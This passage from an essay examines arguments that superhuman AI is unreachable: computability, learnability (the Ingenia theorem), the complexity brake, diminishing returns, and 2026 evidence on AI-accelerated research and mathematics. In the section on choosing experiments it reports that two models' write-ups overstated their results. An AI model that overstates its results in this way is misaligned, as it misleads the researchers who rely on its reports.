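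The argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of machine. Penrose thinks that the brain is physical and that its non-computable powers come from quantum processes that present physics doesn't explain. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), summarised Penrose's view as the claim that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. That would make the task harder, but physicists sometimes discover new physics. Chalmers argued in his 2010 paper, which *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes, that if brains use non-algorithmic quantum processes, engineers might build artificial systems that use them too. Lucas himself allowed that people might one day create something out of silicon with a mind of its own, but he denied that it would be a machine in his sense.

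The argument also doesn't support the optimal-brain claim. Even if the brain does something computers can't, it might do it slowly and badly, and a device designed around the same physics might do it much better. The argument would give some support to the unreachable-technology claim by ruling out conventional computers, but it would not rule out biological approaches or unconventional hardware.

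### Learning a mind from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an apparent proof of the unreachable-technology claim. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like abilities exists in principle. But they argue that finding such a program is intractable, whatever learning method engineers use.

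They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task much easier than a real engineer's:

- Her data contain no errors, noise or bias.
- She can use any learning method, present or future, at no cost.
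- A suitable program definitely exists.
- Her method only has to succeed some of the time.
- The resulting program only has to behave in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

Let n be the number of bits that describe a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

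> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, it is 1 per cent. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it mustn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, that is one in a million, so a program that is right 1.0001 per cent of the time would pass. The probability that her method finds such a program also mustn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their result, the Ingenia theorem, is that it is intractable.

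### How the proof works

The proof depends on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program predicts the labels more than a negligible amount better than a coin toss. That amount is

> 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and n = 10,000, it is about one in 10³⁰. The solver has to say which of the two is true.

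In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that distinguishing between these possibilities is NP-hard, even though they are far apart. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

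1. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M several times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so M can't exist.

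They conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only because nobody has tested it rigorously and which behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also think that building a mind piece by piece can't work, because a way to quickly build the parts and quickly join them would be a fast method for building the whole.

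Even if the proof were sound, "intractable" would be a weaker claim than "impossible at human scale". Intractability describes how the work grows as n increases, not how much work a particular n requires. At n = 1,000, a method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs only about 21,000 steps, though it is intractable by the usual definition, while a method that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable but needs 10³⁰. To show that a human-like mind is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate the work at the relevant n, and the theorem doesn't provide that estimate.

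### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

A more serious problem is that the proof uses D in two ways. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. In step 2, M receives strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour perfectly could fail on them without contradiction.

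The proof works if M has to learn from every such distribution. But then it shows only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those pictures is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which a beginner could program in a few minutes.

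Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, image-recognition networks often apply the same small detector at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately to recognise a cat in each corner. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

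His criticism also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's favourable conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make her task easier, but she must also succeed with every possible D, which makes it harder, perhaps enormously so. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that the first effect outweighs the second.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, shows how much the choice of cases matters. The problem is to decide whether a set of rules can all hold at once. Suppose a host is planning a dinner under these rules:

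- Ann or Ben must come.
- If Ann comes, Carl must come.
- If Ben comes, Carl must come.
- If Carl comes, Dora must come.
- Ann and Dora can't both come.

Four possible guests make 16 possible lists, but the host doesn't have to try them all. If Carl stayed away, Ann and Ben would have to stay away too, which would break the first rule. So Carl comes, which means Dora comes, Ann doesn't, and Ben does.

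With 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ lists, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. But if every rule mentions at most two people, as these do, the host can pick a guest, guess whether they are coming, and follow the consequences. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the host tries the opposite. If it doesn't, the host keeps it and never needs to reconsider. This takes at most 200 guesses. Computer scientists call this special case 2-SAT.

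Rules about three people, such as "Ann, Ben or Carl must come", can break the chain, because if Ann stays away, either of the others might come and the host has to guess again. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of such rules, and most computer scientists think none exists. Many large cases are still easy. Engineers who check chip designs can solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because their rules have structure that software can exploit. Among randomly generated problems with three people per rule, the hardest tend to have a little over four rules per guest.

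*10 quick takes about AGI* explains that even a superintelligence would have no fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard belief that some problems in NP have no fast solution). A person or a machine might still solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity, accepting an approximate answer or finding a way to avoid the problem. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to calling one satisfiability problem intractable because the general problem is NP-hard, without checking whether it is an instance of 2-SAT, which can be solved quickly.

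None of this proves that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. There are distributions that no known learner can learn. Cryptographers design functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and a defender of the theorem could argue that human behaviour includes such functions, since a person can work through a cipher by hand.

Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the person's intermediate steps, the task may become much easier. If the data omit both those steps and the key, no learner can predict the result, but neither can another person, so a machine that fails there hasn't fallen short of human ability. To match people, it would need only to follow the procedure once it has the key. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely and find some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn and important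 to intelligence.

The dispute has continued since 2024. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. His *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) classifies sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they assert. It puts Penrose's argument mainly under uncomputability and the Ingenia theorem under learnability, meaning that a program might exist but no feasible amount of data would lead to it. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of other arguments are also about learnability, even when they seem to assert a stronger limit. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which made it possible to find the faulty step.

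### Evolution and children

A proof that nobody can produce a human-like mind must be consistent with the ways such minds already arise. Penrose's argument is, because it allows for physical processes that computers can't imitate. But those processes must then have come into use in brains through natural selection, without any understanding of physics, which makes it harder to believe that physicists will never discover them.

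Guerzhoy (2026) applies the same test to arguments from intractability. Suppose that speakers of human language arose through ordinary physical processes, and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept such an unlikely event. A simpler explanation is that the problem is hard only in the worst case, which evolution didn't face.

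Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating every nervous system for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. If each operation tested one possibility, that would be enough to try every string of 147 bits, but the human genome has about six billion bits. Evolution can't have searched blindly through that many possibilities, so it must have exploited structure, such as the fact that a small change to a working animal sometimes makes it work slightly better. Our ancestors may also have been lucky, but ordinary luck isn't a reason to think the problem is intractable.

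Evolution never faced Dr. Ingenia's problem, as van Rooij and colleagues could point out, because it had no examples of human behaviour to match and any animal that reproduced was good enough. But engineers don't have to face her problem either. They can copy a brain, or reward a program for winning games and proving theorems rather than for acting like a person. A program that always found a better answer than any human would give is the kind premise B requires, but it would count as a failure under the formal definition because its answers would lie outside B_s.

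Children face something close to Dr. Ingenia's problem. They watch what people do and say in various situations, and within a few years they behave in human-like ways far more often than chance. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task, but Dr. Ingenia could start with the same advantage. She can use any learning method, and if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, one of those methods is a simulation of a child's brain. The simulation would learn human behaviour from human examples about as well as a child does. Neither would learn anything from strings labelled by a secret cipher, but children don't need to learn those to grow up.

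## Could research stall before it gets there?

Even if no theorem rules out a superhuman machine, people might never learn how to build one. Minds may be too complicated for people to understand, or research may get harder until it stops. Either possibility supports the unreachable-technology claim only if research stops for good before machines pass the human level. Premise B can still be true even if research takes longer than Kurzweil expects or never speeds up into an intelligence explosion.

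### Can a mind design a greater mind?

The physicist Emerson Pugh reputedly said that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. One defense of the remark is that a full model of a brain needs at least as much storage as the brain itself, so nobody could hold a model of their own brain in their head, let alone the larger model that a greater mind would require.

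No single person has to know every detail of the brain. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no engineer knows them all. Thousands of people each know a portion, and drawings and files contain the rest. An emulated human brain might need a few petabytes of memory, which a data centre could store even though no one could learn it all. Scientific understanding also leaves out most of the detail. A cardiologist can explain how a heart pumps without knowing where each of its cells is.

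The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks the difficulty is a lack of concepts rather than a lack of storage. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys are closed to much of what people know, and more study wouldn't help them. McGinn argues that people are closed to the theory that explains how brains produce consciousness. We can observe experiences only through introspection and neurons only by examining brains, and he argues that neither method gives us the concept that would connect the two.

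This argument is about consciousness, but premise A requires only ability. To use it against superhuman machines, someone would have to show that people are also closed to whatever makes a brain good at solving problems. Closure would also weaken the optimal-brain claim, because it suggests that another kind of mind could grasp what people can't. Deutsch would deny that closure exists, because he thinks people can understand anything that any mind could. And people often make things before they understand them, as they did with steam engines.

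John von Neumann considered a more general worry about machines that build machines. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he observed that a builder seems to need a complete description of its product as well as the equipment to make it, so one would expect the product to be simpler than the builder. Living things don't follow this rule, since some simple organisms have had much more complicated descendants. Von Neumann described a set of machines that doesn't follow it either:

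- A builds any machine from a coded description of it.
- B copies any description.
- C controls the other two. It makes A build the machine in the description, makes B copy the description, and attaches the copy to the new machine.

Let D be the combination of A, B and C. If D receives a description of itself, it builds another D with its own copy of the description, and so reproduces. If it receives a description of D + F, where F is some extra part, it builds D + F, a more complicated machine than D. No part of D has to understand the description, because A only follows it and B only copies it.

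Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equally or more complicated ones. That refutes the rule that nothing can make something greater than itself, but complexity isn't intelligence, and the builder still needs a source for the description of the more complicated machine. In nature, new descriptions come from copying errors, and natural selection removes most of the bad ones.

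The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that anyone knows whether people are above the corresponding threshold for intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he criticizes enthusiasts for assuming that people are clever enough to design a machine that could start runaway growth in intelligence, when "we may or may not have enough intelligence". Von Neumann's argument doesn't answer this objection. But the builders need less intelligence if they have to work out less of the design themselves.

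### Building without understanding

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of practice, to play draughts better than the person who had written its program. Samuel's program scored a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It played against a copy of itself and adjusted the weights whenever its score for a position differed from the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Samuel needed only a procedure for improving the weights, so he didn't have to know the best ones himself.

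Developers train neural networks in a similar way, with far more weights. To reduce the error, L, the computer repeatedly changes each weight w by the rule

> new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. The rule works even if nobody knows what any particular weight is for.

This greatly weakens the self-understanding argument. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) made a similar reply, that scanning may let people simulate systems they don't understand. Training goes further because it doesn't need a brain to copy.

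However, training needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. In many fields people can do this even for a mind greater than their own, contrary to what a sceptic might argue. A weak chess player can tell that an opponent is stronger by losing, and a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Research strategy is harder to judge, because a good plan and a bad one may look equally sensible until somebody has spent two years on each. But people can eventually tell from the results which plan was better, so this difficulty makes progress slower rather than impossible.

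### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that the necessary understanding would be slow to arrive. In passages reproduced by *Existential risk from AI*, they say that scientists need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and thought it was already affecting brain science. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

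They also argued that a map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough for a programmer to simulate its flight. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce most of what the worm does, which supports this argument.

Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue only that greater-than-human machine intelligence will take longer to arrive, and it does support that claim. As AI Impacts notes, it is hard to tell from a qualitative description of slow progress whether a field will reach a given point by a given date. It is even harder to tell that the field will never reach it.

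To argue that research will never get there, rather than get there later, someone would have to argue that the amount left to learn will always grow at least as fast as knowledge does. But the brain doesn't become more complicated as people study it, even though their estimate of its complexity grows. That estimate can keep rising for a long time, but a brain has a finite number of parts, and most of the detail below the level of molecules probably makes no difference to thought.

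A better argument for "never" is that researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and this may take longer as discoveries accumulate. Suppose they now reach the frontier of their field at 30, and this age rises by one year every decade. After 400 years, they would reach it at 70 and have hardly any working life left. Specialisation can delay this, because each person then has less to learn, but a problem that requires many specialities at once might remain out of reach.

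Machines could help with this problem, because a computer can store an entire scientific literature and pass it to a copy of itself in minutes. David Thorstad is otherwise pessimistic about research in his arguments against an intelligence explosion, but he accepts that artificial agents handle large stocks of knowledge well.

Another of Allen and Greaves's premises looks weaker now than when they wrote it. They claimed that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Developers in 2026 lack that understanding, but slow progress in neuroscience has not stopped them from building systems that can do several hours of research work unaided. Those systems are not superhuman general intelligences.

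### Doubts about runaway growth

Despite the title of his paper, Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He thinks the singularity is improbable, but he defines it as a runaway in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially.

One of Walsh's reasons is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. A network that learns to recognise speech doesn't get better at designing networks. People, too, find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general. Walsh pointed out that deep learning had not improved itself, and that researchers had worked hard for every improvement to its algorithms. If this remained true, he wrote, people might have to program superhuman machines "painfully" themselves. Progress would then be slower than enthusiasts hope, but it would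 still lead to the kind of machine that premise B requires.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes a more detailed case against runaway growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He thinks such an unusual prediction needs unusually good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

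Good ideas become harder to find, because researchers usually find the easy ones first. In the United States, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent much more on that research. Chips are also getting closer to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

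Bottlenecks are another reason. If a fraction p of some process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

> 1/(1 − p)

times as fast. Speeding up nine-tenths of the work therefore makes the process at most ten times as fast. Finally, more computing power brings less than proportional gains. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvements in performance.

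Thorstad concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't met their burden of proof. He writes that his arguments don't imply that such an explosion is physically impossible. They therefore support slower progress, and they address a much more ambitious prediction than premise B. Some writers he discusses imagine machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person, while premise B requires only a machine somewhat better than the best people.

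Thorstad's example of computer chips also shows how far a field can advance while its research becomes less productive. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. He reasonably says that spending can't keep growing as it did. If it stops growing, diminishing returns will slow progress much more. Suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the one before. If research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, the steps will come about 23 years apart. If effort stays constant and the first step takes one year, ten steps will take 1,023 years and twenty will take about a million.

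If many such steps remain, a sceptic could use this to argue that superhuman machines are unreachable in practice. Thorstad doesn't estimate how many remain, and his own conclusion doesn't require an estimate.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, objects that progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last, because better machines can also do more research. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the previous one. If the improved machines do three times as much research per year, the next doubling will take two-thirds as long. If they do one and a half times as much, it will take a third longer. Growth accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but it doesn't stop at a ceiling in either case.

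### Why diminishing returns don't mean never

Returns can diminish in different ways, with very different results. Suppose the best humans have an ability of 100 and machines start at 60.

| Gain in each year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventual limit | Passes 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 10, 5, … | 95 | 99.96 | 100 | Never |
| 30, 15, 7.5, … | 112.5 | 119.9 | 120 | In year 2 |
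| 10, 5, 3⅓, … (10 divided by the year) | 78.3 | 89.3 | None | In year 31 |
| 1, ½, ⅓, … (1 divided by the year) | 61.8 | 62.9 | None | After about 10^17 years |

Every row has diminishing returns, but only the top one supports the unreachable-technology claim. When each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, and the gain in the first year is g, the total of all future gains is

> g/(1 − r).

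With r = ½, this is 2g. Machines that start at 60 need to gain more than 40 points to pass people, so g must be greater than 20. With a first gain of 21 instead of 20, they would pass 100 in the fifth year. Diminishing returns are compatible with every result in the table, so a sceptic who relies on them needs to know both the current rate of progress and how quickly it is falling.

In Walsh's example, each generation of a machine gains half as much intelligence as the last, so its intelligence never more than doubles. That is true if the first gain is at most half of the starting level. But a machine that starts at 60% of the human level and doubles reaches 120%, so even with this limit it can end above the human level. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam describes a similar doubling that starts from an AI already more intelligent than its builders.

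The bottom row shows the opposite danger. A process with no limit can be so slow that the lack of a limit makes no practical difference. In that row, machines would pass people after roughly ten million times the present age of the universe. So even if progress has no ceiling, people may never reach the goal.

The numbers are invented, and real intelligence has no scale like this one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Whether progress seems to be slowing can therefore depend on the measure. Suppose a program's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent. Its gains in accuracy are shrinking, but its average number of tasks per error rises from 5 to 10 to 20, so its gains on that measure are growing. Walsh similarly observes that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale.

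The choice of scale can affect whether progress counts as "slower", but not whether a machine has passed people. That depends only on which performance is better, so a machine that beats the best humans on one of these scales also beats them on the other.

### AI research done by AI

Walsh was right in 2016 that learning algorithms weren't improving themselves. By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research on their successors, and several organisations had tried to measure the effect.

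One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and about 10-fold at the newer one. Most of the tasks involve software, so these figures are weak evidence about other kinds of work, but we would not expect to see them if the field were running out of progress.

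METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research.

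Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The scores also come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress during the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in that finding. The finding also covers too short a period to settle whether research will ever get there.

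Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published by The News International at the end of November.

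The disagreement matters much less for premise B than for an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to accelerate. Google DeepMind's index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, and steady progress will eventually pass any fixed level if it continues.

AI can do a lot of research work without speeding up the whole process very much, and OpenAI's figures suggest that one reason is its uneven success across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents went from completing 23 per cent to 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent of those that take four to eight hours. Some of that rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. Success varied from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished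 models to users.

OpenAI's models improved less dramatically. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI's models improved about 17 per cent faster, rather than twice as fast.

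This is what we would expect from Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If agents instantly did 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would be only 1.85 times as fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI warned in its September report that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they become a larger share of researchers' work, and that computing power could too.

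### Choosing experiments and having ideas

Deciding what to try may be the hardest part of research to automate. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an AI agent. Staff thought they were still better than the agents at judging which directions were promising, but one doubted that this advantage would last.

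Two studies from October 2026 tested parts of this ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

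Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered and that was new to the models. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the human method was not new to them, and they still didn't fully solve the task.

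These results suggest that the best models are good at choosing the next experiment once someone has set a problem, but much weaker at inventing a new method. This weakness is a plausible bottleneck for an intelligence explosion, because machines that depend on people for ideas can't improve much faster than people come up with them. If coming up with ideas takes a fifth of research time and machines never learn to do it, automating everything else would make research at most five times as fast.

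But research that moves five times as fast has not stalled. Until a few years ago, people had all the ideas and did nearly all the other work, and AI still improved. The weakness of machines could make superhuman intelligence unreachable only if people also ran out of ideas, and these studies give no evidence of that.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts are only opinions, but they can show how seriously experts take the possibility that research will stall. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both are within the range Walsh predicted for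 superhuman AI ten years earlier.

These dates assume that the milestone will arrive this century. A forecaster who gives it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. We can't tell from the medians alone how many forecasters have such doubts. The milestone also falls a little short of superhuman general intelligence, which means outperforming the best humans rather than the top tenth of each profession. Even a forecaster who gave the milestone no chance this century would not have to conclude that it will never arrive, because premise B has no deadline.

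## What the AI systems of 2026 show about each claim

Researchers can test the machines that already exist, even though forecasts can't settle whether people will ever build a superhuman mind. In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but the best models still fell short on research tasks that competent employees do in their jobs.

### What counts as superhuman

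A machine that beats everyone at one task shows that the brain isn't the best possible system for that task. The optimal-brain claim is about general intelligence, so a single existing machine would have to exceed people across fields to refute it. A chess program and a separate proof-writing program aren't a counterexample unless somebody can combine them.

It also matters whether the machine has to beat a typical expert, the best expert, or everyone in a field working together for decades. Superhuman general intelligence requires more than matching typical experts, but it doesn't require beating a whole field, because premise A compares machines with individual people.

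Giving a machine an open problem compares it with the whole field, because no one has solved the problem yet. The comparison is uneven because only a few people have worked on some open problems, and a machine that solves one might still fail at problems that people solved long ago.

Beating the best expert in every field is a demanding standard, as some invented scores show.

| | Mathematics | Law | Biology |
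| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best mathematician | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Best lawyer | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Best biologist | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Machine | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The machine loses to the best expert every time, so it doesn't have superhuman general intelligence. But no person comes close to its overall ability. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as breadth could say the machine already makes premise A true.

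### Vinge's signs that no singularity is coming

When Vinge described how hardware design might stall, he also listed other signs to expect if no singularity was coming.

| What Vinge expected without a singularity | The position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s | Clock speeds stalled in about 2005, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing |
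| Nobody can automate the design work | AI does part of it, with people still steering |
| Powerful hardware that nobody can push further | Models are still gaining abilities |
| Nothing ever "wakes up" | Nobody has an agreed test |
| No intellectual runaway | Laboratories disagree about whether AI is speeding up their progress |
| A golden age, and "an end of progress" | Progress in mathematics has sped up enormously |

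Measurements by OpenAI support the entry on new abilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November for how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the average error, on a logarithmic scale, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems when it reached 0.76, even though these improvements look small. Pachocki expects more major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knows the lowest value a model can reach, so the figures don't show how much further the error can fall.

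Most of Vinge's signs are therefore missing, which is evidence against the failure he had in mind. He expected the same signs if critics such as Penrose were right about machines. Research could still stall later for another reason. There has been no undisputed runaway, but we would also expect that if machines are going to pass people slowly.

### From games to open problems

Machines first became superhuman in games. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. These programs showed that human brains aren't optimal for chess or Go, but each program could play only one game.

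Mathematics is a harder test of general ability, because a proof may need ideas from anywhere in the subject. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had described such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

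On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples to conjectures. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42 per cent of the results.

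The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, each problem on which the model made progress would have cost only about $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems were beyond the model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Those data would show whether the failures have something in common.

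Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and that Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October and had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

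Wang won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026, so here the models went further than one of the world's best experts had on closely related problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compares machines with the whole profession. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At an annual rate, it is 16 times the record. Some of these solutions came from people working with a lot of help from AI, and mathematicians had never devoted all their time to these 100 problems. Even so, it is hard to explain a jump of that size without accepting djbinder's conclusion that AI is now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

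### Two results about limits

OpenAI's models have also produced theorems about limits on computation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns satisfiability problems with n variables and at most three variables per rule. It holds that, in the worst case, every method needs at least about

> 2^(δn)

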